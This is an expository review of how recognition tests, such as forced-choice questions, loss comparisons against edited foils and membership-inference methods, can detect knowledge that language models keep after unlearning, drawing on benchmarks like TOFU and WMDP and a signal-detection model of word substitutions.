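# Whether stronger recognition tests reveal knowledge that language models keep after unlearning

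## Recognition, recall and unlearning

Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data or knowledge. Developers of large language models may want this because privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR let people demand the deletion of their data, because a model may reproduce copyrighted books, or because some scientific knowledge could help an attacker build a weapon. The usual test is to question the model and see whether it still produces the information. But people often recognise things they cannot recall, and a language model may likewise pick out a fact from a set of alternatives even when it fails to state it. Researchers therefore want to know whether recognition tests, especially sensitive ones, find knowledge that simpler questioning misses.

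*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical model trained to forget the German historian Wilhelm Wattenbach, who was born in Rantzau. The model would answer "Berlin" if asked an open question about his birthplace, but would choose Rantzau if given the options Vienna, Rantzau and Berlin. The paper's measurements are consistent with this. They come from a model treated with WHP+, an unlearning method that hides facts about a person among false ones by inserting the person's name into passages about other people. The resulting model answered that Wattenbach had been Chancellor of Germany. Yet on 238 five-option questions about the ten people it should have forgotten, it chose correctly 36.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% before unlearning and 20% for blind guessing.

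The model may make a correct choice like this because it kept the fact, because it guessed, or because the options gave the answer away. For instance, a German name makes a German birthplace likely even to a reader who has never heard of the man.

Random guessing, which scores 20% on average, would almost never reach 36.7% over 238 independent questions. But these questions are not independent, and accuracy for the five pairs of people ranged from 18% to 72%, so the average depends heavily on a few people. Clues in the answer options are harder to rule out as an explanation. A second method, DF-MCQ, lowered the score to 18.9%, but this does not show that the options contain no clues. DF-MCQ trains the model to spread its probability evenly over the options whenever a question concerns the person, which would suppress the use of clues along with the knowledge. Testing for clues would require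 the score of a model that never read about these people, and that score is missing.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, give a reason to take such clues seriously. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about invented authors and trained a small model on up to 500 of them. The model's accuracy then rose on held-out questions, which they say were about different authors. Facts about one invented person cannot reveal another's birthplace, so the model had presumably learned patterns in how the correct options were written.

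### Recall tests and recognition tests

In a recall test, the model must produce the information itself, given a question or the start of a text. Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, trained models on sentences they had never seen, then gave them the first half of each sentence and scored how closely their completions matched the rest. In a recognition test, the model must distinguish the true or trained item from one or more false or unseen alternatives, called foils.

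A yes/no test presents one item at a time, such as "Was Wilhelm Wattenbach born in Rantzau?" Its weakness is response bias, a tendency to say yes or no regardless of the item. In an extreme case, Sun and colleagues found that the WHP+ model said yes to every yes/no question about a person it should have forgotten, so it scored 100% on the true statements and 0% on the false ones. If the test had included only true statements, the model would have appeared to know every fact tested.

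A forced-choice test puts the true item next to its foils and requires exactly one choice. *Recognition Testing*, an online psychology text from Psych Web, explains that this removes the bias towards yes and makes the test sensitive, because people who believe they are guessing usually do better than chance. Chance level is one divided by the number of options, so it is 50% with one foil and 25% with three. Habits such as preferring the first option can still distort the score. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) therefore counts a question as known only if the model answers it correctly under every rotation of the option order. With four options, a model that always picks option A is right in only one rotation, so it fails. A model that favours one answer's wording for no good reason will still pass all four rotations if that answer happens to be right, so some lucky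 guesses still count as knowledge.

An experimenter can give a language model a recognition test by asking it, as in the examples so far, or by comparing the probabilities it assigns to two texts. A language model works through a text token by token (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to each possible continuation. The loss of a text is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next:

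loss(x) = −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here n is the number of tokens. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.5, its loss is 0.69. If it gives every token a probability of 0.1, its loss is 2.30. Orhan treats a lower loss as greater familiarity. A trial counts as correct if the trained sentence has a lower loss than the foil, and chance accuracy is 50%.

This procedure does not require the model to reply, so refusals do not affect it. But loss depends on much besides memory. Pretrained models generally assign lower loss to ordinary sentences than to strings of random words before they have studied either, although Orhan found that a single exposure to the random strings reversed this preference. When both items were ordinary, unrelated sentences, Orhan drew the study sentences and the foils at random from the same pool so that neither group would be systematically easier to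 predict. Random assignment does not help when the experimenter makes the foil by editing the trained sentence, because the edit may make the sentence less natural.

"Multiple-choice accuracy" can refer to several different measurements, two of which Feng and colleagues distinguish. In the first, the evaluator lists the options in the prompt and takes the letter, A to D, to which the model gives the highest probability. In the second, the evaluator leaves out the letters and takes the answer whose text has the highest average log-probability after the question, which is the same as the lowest loss. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) uses a variant of the second, summing the log-probabilities instead of averaging them, which tends to favour short answers.

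### Sensitive tests and demanding tests

A "stronger" memory test can mean a more sensitive one, which can detect a weak trace, or a more demanding one, which the model passes only if the trace holds fine detail. More demanding tests tend to be less sensitive. Psych Web, for example, describes free recall as both the most demanding measure of memory and the least sensitive.

The same tension exists within recognition tests, where it depends on the foil. One of Orhan's study sentences is about people who "start out with money" of their own and have "no obligation" to hand it over. His foil replaces *obligation* with *duty*. Because this single-word substitution hardly changes the meaning, a model needs a trace of the exact word to reject the foil. A multi-word substitution might also change *start out* to *begin* and *money* to *cash*. The model could then reject the foil without having kept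 traces of all three original wordings.

The single-word foil is therefore the more demanding test, but the multi-word foil, which is easier to reject, may be more sensitive. This is uncertain because each additional replacement could make the foil sound odd, and a model can reject an odd sentence without having seen the original. Orhan's comparison fits the general pattern. His models rejected unrelated sentences more reliably than single-word foils and paraphrases, although accuracy was very high throughout. However, these models had just studied the sentences and had not undergone unlearning.

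A test's sensitivity matters more when the claim is that knowledge is gone. A model that passes the *obligation*/*duty* test holds a detailed trace, but a model that fails it may still have kept most of the sentence. Failing a test is evidence that the knowledge is gone only if a weak trace would have been enough to pass.

### The aim of unlearning and its benchmarks

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) divides the training data into a forget set, which the developer wants to remove, and a retain set, which is everything else. The aim is for the unlearned model to behave like the retrained reference, a model trained on the retain set alone.

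The reference is the right comparison because a model that was never trained on the material does not score zero. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, measured this with questions about fictional authors. Their metric, ROUGE-L recall, is roughly the share of the correct answer's words that reappear in the same order in the model's answer. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 before training on these authors and 0.98 afterwards. The 0.36 cannot reflect knowledge of the authors, and part of it probably comes from answers that repeat words of the question. Residual knowledge is therefore the information about the forget set that a model retains beyond what the reference has. A score well below the reference is also suspicious, because a model can avoid the right answer more often than the reference does only if something in it still distinguishes that answer from others.

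Retraining a large model from scratch usually takes too much compute, so TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) tests unlearning on invented facts that a model learns only through fine-tuning. It consists of 200 fictitious author profiles written by GPT-4, each with 20 questions and answers. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to remove 2, 10 or 20 authors. They can produce a reference model for comparison with little compute by repeating the fine-tuning without those authors.

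TOFU also contains a recognition test based on probabilities, the truth ratio. For a question about the genre in which the invented author Carmen Montenegro writes, the test uses a paraphrase of the true answer (historical fiction) and five false answers in the same style, such as romance. The truth ratio is the average length-adjusted probability of the false answers divided by that of the true one. A value below 1 means that the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the false answers receive on average. Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase because training may have inflated the probability of the exact original wording. They then use a statistical test to compare the distribution of truth ratios in the unlearned model with that in the reference. When the task was to forget two authors, the statistical test distinguished every model produced by their four baseline methods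 from the reference. They also warn of an "illusion of forgetting", in which a model begins to answer wrongly while the probability of the true answer does not change.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, tests real knowledge. For *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues had experts write four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry that cover knowledge close to the dangerous kind but leave out the most sensitive details. One version of the paper reports 4,157 questions, while *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports 3,668 in the public release. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) notes that evaluators commonly count unlearning as successful when the model stops selecting the correct option.

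WMDP scores are usually compared with chance accuracy, 25%, rather than with the score of a model retrained without the hazardous data, which makes intermediate scores hard to interpret. Feng and colleagues cite a model whose accuracy on the biology questions fell from 64.4% to 29.9% after unlearning. With nearly 1,300 questions, the remaining five points above chance are unlikely to be luck. But a model that knows general biology and nothing hazardous might rule out some of the options, and without a retrained model for comparison, we can't tell how much of the excess comes from that.

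### How the main methods work

Ordinary training lowers the loss on the training texts. Gradient ascent instead raises the loss on the forget set to try to undo what training did. The loss has no upper limit, so gradient ascent can keep raising it indefinitely, and Zhang and colleagues found that models soon produce gibberish on every subject.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) was their remedy. It treats each forget-set answer as a response that the model should disprefer, and minimises

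(2/β) · average of log(1 + (p_new / p_old)^β)

where p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the current and the original model give to the answer, and β is a setting. Once p_new has fallen far below p_old the expression is close to zero and the push fades, which delays the collapse. As β approaches zero, the method turns back into gradient ascent.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues first called CUT, changes the model's internal activations. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes how the training moves activations for forget-set text towards a fixed random vector while keeping those for retain-set text near their original values.

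These differences affect what a recognition test can detect. Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of particular wordings, which is also what a loss comparison measures. A test on the trained wording may therefore show forgetting where a test on a paraphrase would not.

In an early case, how much a model seemed to have forgotten depended on the test. Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich trained a model to forget Harry Potter, using text in which generic terms replaced the series' special terms. Familiarity fell by 77% on their measure, which rated how well the model continued Harry Potter passages. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), Lynch, Guo and colleagues gave the same model trivia questions. It nearly matched the original model on two-choice questions and outperformed it on short-answer ones. Short-answer questions test recall, so the difference between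 recognition and recall can't fully explain the conflicting results. Lynch and colleagues suspected that the familiarity measure favored the unlearning method, because a high score requires the special terms that the training taught the model to avoid.

### Safety fine-tuning

Safety fine-tuning trains a model to refuse harmful requests but does not aim to remove the knowledge behind the answers. Li and colleagues proposed unlearning partly because users can get round refusals with jailbreaks, prompts built to bypass the training, whereas a model without the knowledge would have nothing to reveal. A safety-tuned model can recognise a hazardous fact among four options even if its training worked, but the same result from an unlearned model counts against the unlearning if it exceeds what the reference achieves.

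Refusal and forgetting overlap in practice. One of the baseline methods in TOFU trains the model to answer "I do not know the answer" to questions about the forgotten authors, and Sun and colleagues treat refusal as a sign of successful unlearning, since a well-behaved model should refuse when it lacks the knowledge. A model may therefore refuse whether or not it still has the knowledge. Telling these cases apart requires a measurement that does not depend on whether the model answers, such as comparing losses or, as in Dingeto's work, reading the activations directly.

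## How the number of substituted words affects a recognition test

When a test compares a model's loss on a sentence with its loss on a foil, an altered version of that sentence, the result depends on how the experimenter builds the foil. Replacing three words of Orhan's sentence about money and obligation, rather than one, tests for a faint trace of the original in three places. If the trace makes each original word slightly more probable, these small differences should add up.

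Signal detection theory, a standard account of decisions under uncertainty, gives a way to estimate how much the number of substituted words affects a recognition test. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the theory separates how well the evidence distinguishes two cases from how cautiously the decision-maker responds. Only the first matters here, because comparing two losses is a forced choice.

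### Adding up the evidence

The calculation that follows is a simplified model with numbers chosen for illustration, not a finding about any language model.

A text's total loss is the sum of its tokens' losses, so each substitution contributes to the difference in total loss between a foil and its original. Suppose these contributions vary, with mean b + m and standard deviation s. Here b is the effect of fluency, meaning how much better the original word fits the sentence than its replacement does for a language model that has never seen the text, and m is the effect of memory.

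After k substitutions the mean difference is k(b + m). If the amounts vary independently, high and low values partly cancel, and the standard deviation grows only with the square root of k. If they tend to be high or low together, with correlation r, they cancel less. The language model chooses correctly when the total is above zero. For normally distributed amounts, this gives

accuracy = Φ( (b + m)√k / (s√(1 + (k − 1)r)) )

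where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, so that Φ(0) is 50%.

When s = 1, m = 0.3 and b = 0 (the original words and their replacements fit equally well), accuracy is 62% with one substitution and 73% with four independent ones. If the substitutions are correlated with r = 0.5, four give only 65%, and no number of them could give more than about 66%.

Psychologists have used a similar rule to model human memory. *The consequences of differentiation in episodic memory* (Criss, 2006) describes the REM model (Retrieving Effectively from Memory), which represents an item as a list of features. Each feature that differs between the test item and the stored trace multiplies the strength of the match by a constant, 0.3 in the paper's simulations, so every mismatch subtracts the same amount on a logarithmic scale. Features missing from the trace do not affect the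 match, and after one presentation the trace holds only about a third of the item's features.

A language model's trace may be patchy in the same way, which is another reason to replace several words. Suppose that memory adds 0.3 at one word in four and nothing at the other three. Replacing one of the four at random gives 53% on average, because it usually misses the remembered word. Replacing all four gives 56%. If the experimenter knew which word the model remembered, replacing only that word would give 62%, because the other three substitutions only add noise.

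### The fluency of the original

These examples assumed that b is zero. Now let b be 0.5, with s = 1, m = 0.3 and r = 0 as before:

| Words replaced | Accuracy of a model that never saw the text | Accuracy of a model that saw it | Gap in points | Gap on the standardised scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.1% | 78.8% | 9.7 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 76.0% | 87.1% | 11.1 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 84.1% | 94.5% | 10.4 | 0.60 |
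| 9 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 5.9 | 0.90 |

A model that never saw the text scores 69% when one word is replaced and 84% when four are. The same rise in an unlearned model is therefore not evidence that replacing more words uncovered hidden knowledge. Only a gap between the scores of the unlearned model and the retrained reference can be evidence of it.

The gap in percentage points is a poor measure of how much evidence the foils provide. It is nearly the same for one substituted word as for four, and much smaller for nine, because both models' accuracies are approaching 100%. The standardised scale avoids this problem by converting each accuracy into the z that would produce it and then subtracting one z from the other. On that scale, the gap doubles between one word and four. Four-word foils also help an evaluator who only counts correct answers, because accuracies near 100% vary less from sample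 to sample. If the two models' errors are independent, the gap reaches two standard errors with about 160 pairs of one-word foils but only about 70 pairs of four-word foils.

Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, measured b in OLMo-2, a family of language models with public training data. The test used 92 pairs of sentences. Each pair had an original from the middle of one of six well-known novels and a copy with one content word replaced by a near-synonym, such as *cottage* for *house*. Nik Khah confirmed that the edited sentences did not occur in the main training corpus. At every model size, the original had the lower loss in at least 92% of pairs, typically by about 0.4 per token. At that rate, changing one word in a 15-token sentence raises its total loss by about 6.

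If memory were responsible, the difference should grow with the number of times a sentence occurs in the training data. It did not in the models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, although the counts ranged from fewer than ten to hundreds. In the 13-billion-parameter model it rose from 0.33 to 0.57, but the uncertainty intervals overlapped. Memory seems to play a larger part in a separate set of twelve famous lines, which typically occurred about 1,200 times. For these lines, the difference grew more with model size than it did for the ordinary sentences, from 0.55 in the smallest model to 0.93 in the largest. Nik Khah concludes that a test of whether the original scores higher than its edited version would be "a fluency detector" for the ordinary sentences.

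In the formula, 92% accuracy with one substitution (s = 1) means that b + m is about 1.4, so the fluency advantage in these sentences was probably much larger than the 0.5 in the table. If b is 1.4 and m is 0.3, a model that never saw the text scores 92% with one replaced word, and a model that saw it scores 96%. With four replaced words, both score above 99% and the gap shrinks to 0.2 points. Extra substitutions would then make accuracy almost useless as a measure of memory, even though the losses contain more evidence.

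The same doubt applies to Orhan's single-word foils. A model that had never studied his sentence might already prefer *obligation* to *duty*, because its writer chose the word that fitted the sentence. We therefore can't tell from the high accuracy after study how much of the preference came from studying the sentence.

The size of b also depends on who wrote the original. *DetectLLM* (2023) reports that small rewrites make both human and machine text harder for a model to predict, and that the effect is larger for machine text. *DetectGPT* (2023) likewise reports that log-probability drops more on average for model-generated passages than for human-written ones. Benchmarks made of generated text, such as TOFU, may therefore give the original a larger advantage than human prose would. This is uncertain because *DetectGPT*'s hypothesis concerns text scored by the model that wrote it, whereas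 GPT-4 wrote TOFU and researchers test other models on it.

### Removing the effect of fluency

The most direct remedy is to run the same pairs through the retrained reference and subtract its loss difference on each pair from the unlearned model's. If fluency affects the loss equally in both models, b cancels and only the effect of memory remains. Using loss differences also avoids the ceiling, because they can keep growing after accuracy reaches 100%.

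Without a reference, the evaluator can make the same kind of edits to texts that the model never saw, and check whether the trained texts show a larger loss difference. *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison* (Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to infer whether a text had been in a model's training data. It compared each text's loss with the average loss of its "neighbours", copies with one word replaced, and counted the text as trained if its loss was lower by more than a threshold. As Nik Khah points out, the fluency advantage affects both the trained and the unseen texts. It cancels only if the two sets are otherwise similar, which is hard to arrange for a forget set such as the Harry Potter books.

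In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) dealt with the problem before training by taking pairs of sentences with the same meaning and randomly choosing which one of each pair to insert into their models' training data. A model that had seen neither sentence should pick the inserted one half the time on average. They also trained models in the same way without the insertions, and these can serve as the retrained reference.

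Random choice makes b zero on average, but not in each pair. Fluency adds to the effect of memory in half the pairs and counteracts it in the others. If one member of every pair has a fluency advantage of 1.4 and m is again 0.3, accuracy falls to about 55%, compared with 62% for perfectly matched sentences. The test is fair, but detecting the trace requires many pairs.

### When extra substitutions stop helping

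According to the formula, adding substitutions always improves accuracy if they are equally informative and r is below 1. But some real substitutions are more informative than others. If two are independent and equally noisy, adding the second improves accuracy only if its mean contribution is at least 41% of the first's, because the noise from a weaker one outweighs the evidence it adds.

A second substitution may add little to the effect of the first. A language model predicts each word from the words before it, so changing *money* to *cash* in Orhan's sentence affects its predictions for the rest of the sentence. If that change is enough to disrupt recall of the memorized text, the model may no longer give *obligation* a high probability, and replacing that word too would then make little difference. Position also matters, because a replacement can change the loss only at that word and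 the words after it, so one near the beginning can affect more of the sentence than one at the end.

Correlation between substitutions limits the gain from adding more of them, even when each one is informative. Substitutions within a sentence might be correlated because they share a topic, a style and an author, and a model that finds the author's vocabulary unusual will tend to favour every replacement. Hays (1995), in *Analysis of Group Performance in Visual Signal Detection*, tested the effect of correlation in groups of people. Participants looked at displays of nine gauges and decided, alone or together, which of two conditions had produced the readings. Groups did better as they gained members, and worse when Hays made the members' displays correlated. Larger groups also fell further short of ideal performance, but this need not apply to language models, since summing losses involves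 no discussion.

A further risk is that replacements that are each natural alone make a clumsy foil together. *Take a decision* and *make a choice* are both natural variants of *make a decision*, but *take a choice* sounds odd. Mattern and colleagues chose replacements with BERT, a model that predicts missing words from the words on both sides. They blurred the original word's representation rather than hiding the word completely, which would have let BERT replace *great* with *bad* in "The movie was great". For neighbours with several replacements, they added up the scores that each replacement had received in the original sentence, so the procedure doesn't check whether the replacements suit one another.

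In their tests, replacing one word worked better than replacing two or three. They had expected that replacing more words might help, since a neighbour that is too similar to the original could receive almost the same loss. The formula is consistent with this result if the extra replacements added more noise than evidence of memorization, but it does not show that this was the reason.

Differences in token count between the original and its foil can also distort the comparison. Suppose an original of 10 tokens has a total loss of 30 and its foil, of 12 tokens, has a total loss of 33. The foil is less probable as a whole, but its average loss per token is 2.75, compared with 3.00 for the original, so a test based on average loss would choose the foil. This can happen when a rare replacement splits into several tokens and the later ones are easy to predict from the first. Total loss tends to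 penalise the longer text instead. Every added substitution is another chance for the lengths to differ, so it is safest to choose replacements with the same number of tokens as the words they replace.

### Pooling many sentences

An experimenter can also make the test more sensitive by testing more sentences instead of changing more words in each. If a model has a 50% chance of success on each of 1,000 independent pairs, the standard error of its accuracy is 1.6 percentage points. A score of 55% is about 3.2 standard errors above chance, and luck alone would produce a score that high less than once in 1,000 tests. A large set of pairs can therefore reveal a trace of knowledge that is barely detectable in any one pair. Fainter traces require many more pairs. A score of 52% would need 6,250 pairs to be as convincing.

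Pooling pairs makes the effect of fluency look as convincing as the effect of retained knowledge. With b = 0.5, a model that never saw the texts scores 69% on one-word foils, which over 1,000 pairs is 12 standard errors above 50%. The right baseline is therefore the retrained reference's score, not 50%.

The pairs must also be close to independent. Suppose the 1,000 pairs cover 50 invented authors, with 20 pairs each, and results for the same author have a correlation of 0.1. By the same rule as for correlated substitutions, the standard error is then 1.7 times as large, so a score of 55% is only 1.9 standard errors above chance.

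Comparing one sentence with many foils brings a more limited gain. Mattern and colleagues set their threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of unseen news summaries. With five neighbours per text, the test detected 3.0% of the summaries that the model had trained on, and with 100 it detected 8.3%. Using 50 neighbours worked almost as well as using 100. Correlation between the comparisons could explain why the gain levels off, and they must be correlated to some extent because each one uses the same original.

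Nik Khah's study shows how faint a trace pooling can detect. It compared the losses of two models of about 7 billion parameters on 747 sentences. One model was from OLMo-2 and the other from Pythia, another family with public training data, and their training corpora contained each sentence a different number of times. Because both models were tested on the same sentences, comparing their losses largely cancels the effect of fluency. If exposure leaves a trace, the model trained on more copies of a sentence should have the lower loss relative to the other. Among sentences from the same novel, this tendency was very weak. The rank correlation was −0.084, where −1 would be a perfect relationship, and randomly shuffled data produced a correlation at least as strong 1.6% of the time. Exposure accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the loss difference. A larger pair of models gave a weaker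 correlation of −0.065, which chance could more easily explain.

A pooled result like this applies to the whole set and does not show which sentences the model remembers. That may be enough to judge whether an unlearning method works on a large forget set. It is less useful when one person asks for the removal of a few sentences, because there are few results to pool, so it matters more that each foil provides as much evidence as possible.

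## Substitution and paraphrase tests on known training text

Measuring how much evidence a foil provides requires knowing which sentences a model has read and how often. Orhan's 2023 experiments met this condition. He collected 6,007 sentences from four Substack blogs, all posted between April and October 2022, too late to be in the models' pretraining data. For each experiment he drew 600 study sentences, trained a model on them for one, two or three passes, and compared its losses on the study sentences and the foils. He used 19 models from four families (BLOOM, OPT, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo), with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, and repeated every experiment four times with different sentences. He also searched for the learning rate and batch size that gave the best memory, so the results show what these models can retain under favourable conditions.

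The foils ranged from unrelated sentences to copies with one changed word, and three of the six conditions used meaningless strings. The last column relates to a later stage, in which Orhan continued training one model on news sentences.

| Studied item | Foil | Recognition during later training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Unrelated sentence | Largely kept |
| Sentence | Paraphrase of the sentence | Largely kept |
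| Sentence | Same sentence with one synonym | Largely kept |
| 25 random words | 25 other random words | Largely kept |
| 25 random words | Ordinary sentence | Fell more sharply |
| Sentence with words and letters shuffled | The sentence before shuffling | Fell more sharply |

After one pass, almost all the models had very high accuracy in all six conditions, and after two passes accuracy was near perfect. Because accuracy was so close to the maximum, the experiment provides little evidence about how much more sensitive one kind of foil is than another.

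The losses before study would help to separate memory from fluency, but Orhan plots them for only two conditions, one with unrelated sentences and one with random words against ordinary sentences. In the first, one pass lowered the loss on the study sentences and left the loss on the foils unchanged, as we would expect if the model had memorised particular sentences.

Recall took more training. Orhan's ROUGE-L score for a completed sentence includes the half given in the prompt, so a completion that shares nothing with the true ending scores about 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. After one pass, no model came close to perfect recall. After two, the best models recalled ordinary sentences very well but were near chance on random words. After three, most models were near perfect on ordinary sentences.

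Part of this gap arises because the tests require different amounts of detail. In a recognition trial, every token of the sentence can contribute a little to the difference in loss, whereas one wrong token early in a completion can make the rest wrong too. Consistent with this, the sentences that a 7-billion-parameter BLOOM model recalled perfectly after one pass were shorter on average than the others, although the model had not assigned them higher probability beforehand.

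The later training is more relevant to hidden knowledge, because it affected recall and recognition differently. After GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, had made three passes over the study sentences, Orhan trained it on news sentences for up to 100,000 updates. Recall of ordinary sentences fell steeply over the first ten or so updates and slowly after that, and it was still above chance at the end. Recognition declined much less. The difference was larger for random words. Recall dropped to chance after about ten updates, but the model could still distinguish the random words it had studied from other random words.

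This finding depends on the foil. When the foil was an ordinary sentence, recognition of studied random words fell sharply, because training on news had made ordinary sentences more probable. A tester who used only those foils might have concluded that the model had lost the strings. However, the forgetting in this test came from unrelated training, while an unlearning method works directly on the forget set and may lower the probabilities that recognition depends on.

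Orhan did not test foils with two, four or eight replaced words. His paraphrases don't isolate the effect of the number of replaced words, because they also change word order. One paraphrase changes "horrifies people who oppose immigration" to "usually horrified by the slogan", and *intrigued* to *interested*. Even if paraphrases and synonym foils had given clearly different accuracies, the number of replaced words would have been only one possible explanation.

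### Near-copies in the training data

In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) varied the number of replaced tokens step by step, but in the training text instead of the foils. They generated 100 sequences of 100 tokens and hid ten versions of each in a collection of books, the original and nine copies that each had a fixed number of tokens replaced. They then fine-tuned CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on the books. To test recognition, they measured how well the ratio of its loss to another model's loss on the same text separated the originals from 100 sequences it had not been trained on.

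The measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen trained text scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5. Ten exact copies gave an AUC of 0.90. When nine of the ten copies each had four tokens replaced, the AUC was 0.87, and when each had 32 replaced, a third of its tokens, it was 0.68. A single copy of the original gave 0.59, so even the most heavily altered copies had strengthened the model's memory of the original.

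The effect presumably also works in reverse, so that training on a sentence makes its near-copies more familiar to the model. A foil that differs by one word would then benefit from most of what the model retained from the original, and only the replaced word and the words after it could distinguish the two.

Near-copies also make residual knowledge harder to define. Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of repeated sequences in the Pile, a large public training corpus, had at least one near-copy with four or fewer replaced tokens. If the forget set contains only the exact text, its near-copies stay in the retain set, and even the retrained reference model will recognise the text to some degree. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) note in *What Really is a Member?* that a test may likewise flag a removed text because the training data still contain related material, such as online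 discussions of it.

### One, two or three replaced words

Mattern and colleagues, also in 2023, used a membership test that detects training texts with the help of "neighbours", copies of a text with some words replaced. They varied the number of words replaced. They fine-tuned a small version of GPT-2 on news summaries, tweets or Wikipedia excerpts and kept an equal number of texts out of training. The table gives the share of training texts that the test detected with 100 neighbours per text when it wrongly flagged 1% of the unseen texts, compared with the 1% that guessing would detect.

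| Words replaced in each neighbour | News summaries | Tweets | Wikipedia excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.29% | 7.35% | 2.32% |
| 2 | 4.09% | 4.86% | 1.76% |
| 3 | 4.18% | 4.37% | 1.44% |

Replacing one word also gave the best results at the two stricter thresholds tested. This does not show that one-word foils are better in a forced choice, because the neighbourhood test uses neighbours differently from foils. In a forced choice, a trial counts as correct if the trained sentence has a lower loss than the foil, such as 3.0 against 3.2. The neighbourhood test compares this difference of 0.2 with a threshold. If many unseen texts also have losses 0.2 below those of their neighbours, the test will classify the sentence as unseen. The test uses the neighbours to estimate how hard the text would be to predict for a model that had not memorised it, and this estimate gets worse as the neighbours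 become less like the original.

The test also averages over 100 neighbours, so one-word neighbours can already probe many places in the text. A forced choice with a single one-word foil probes only one place, so further replacements could help it more. The two-word neighbours may even have covered fewer places than the one-word neighbours, because Mattern and colleagues kept the 100 combinations with the highest total suitability, and just 15 well-rated replacements at different positions can make 105 pairs.

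Another of their comparisons supports using a retrained reference model. They replaced the neighbours with a second model, trained on different texts from the same source, as the measure of difficulty. At a 1% false-alarm rate, this raised detection from 8.3% to 18.9% on news summaries and from 2.3% to 11.7% on Wikipedia. When the second model had trained on news from other categories or another collection, the test detected less than 5% of the news summaries. A reference model therefore helps most when its training closely matches that of the model under test, as it can in TOFU.

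The neighbourhood method did much worse in later tests on pretrained models. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) applied it and four other membership tests to Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. On the largest model trained on deduplicated data, the neighbourhood method had an AUC of 0.52 for Wikipedia and 0.51 for the training corpus as a whole. Code from GitHub was the exception, at 0.66. The researchers attribute the weak results partly to training the models only about once on a large corpus, and partly to overlap between trained and unseen texts. In a separate set of models, detection improved with more passes over the data.

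Models learn about TOFU's fictitious authors through fine-tuning, which can leave a strong trace of particular sentences, but they acquire the hazardous knowledge in WMDP through pretraining. If a loss comparison can barely detect a pretraining document before unlearning, failing to detect it afterwards is almost no evidence that unlearning removed it. The tester therefore has to show that the same test detects the document in the original model.

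Duan and colleagues also came close to a graded comparison of edits. They took passages that the models had read and replaced 1, 10 or 25 tokens with random tokens from the vocabulary. They set loss thresholds at which 1%, 5% or 10% of unseen texts would be wrongly classified as training data. No copy with random replacements was classified as training data at any threshold, even with only one token replaced. When the replacements were similar in meaning to the original tokens, 2% to 3% of the copies were classified as training data at the 10% threshold.

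By this measure, a passage with one randomly replaced token looked less familiar than a passage the model wasn't trained on, so random replacements are useless as foils for detecting memory. Because the edited copies were already at 0% with one token replaced, the loss-based results can't show the effect of replacing another nine or 24 tokens.

### Choosing the verbatim passage among paraphrases

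The loss comparisons described so far require a model's probabilities, which commercial developers often withhold. *DE-COP* (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by showing the model a passage from a book with three paraphrases written by the language model Claude 2.0 and asking it to pick the verbatim text. Each question is repeated with the four options in all 24 possible orders, so a book with 30 passages yields 720 answers. To decide whether a model was trained on a book, the test compares the model's accuracy on that book with its accuracy on books published in 2023 or later, after its training data ended.

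On passages of about 128 tokens from 165 books, the method separated older books from new ones with an average AUC of 0.92 across five models. An established membership test based on each passage's least probable tokens reached 0.84, but a much cruder test, which compared the model's loss on a passage with its loss on the same passage in lower case, reached 0.90.

Duarte and colleagues also compared recognition with recall. On the older books, ChatGPT chose the verbatim passage 72% of the time and Claude 2.1 chose it 73% of the time. When asked to continue a passage from its first 32 tokens, the models came close to the original in only 1.4% and 8.0% of cases, respectively. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because guessing would score 25% on the choice and almost nothing on the completion, so one correct completion is much stronger evidence of memory than one correct choice.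 Even so, the choice test showed signs of familiarity with far more of the text.

The verbatim passage might also stand out for reasons other than memory. To check this, Duarte and colleagues gave the task to ten people, who were right 34% of the time, not far above chance. The participants did better on the new books than on the older ones, while the models did the opposite, so the paraphrases of older books did not make the verbatim passage easier for human readers to spot.

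A language model may, however, use clues that people miss. Some of the participants were not native English speakers, and Duarte and colleagues suspect that they found older books harder because of the formal English. A model trained on more of such prose might easily pick out an old sentence among modern paraphrases. Claude 2.1's AUC for separating old from new books also depended on which model wrote the paraphrases. It was 0.95 with paraphrases by Claude 2.0 and 0.88 with paraphrases by ChatGPT.

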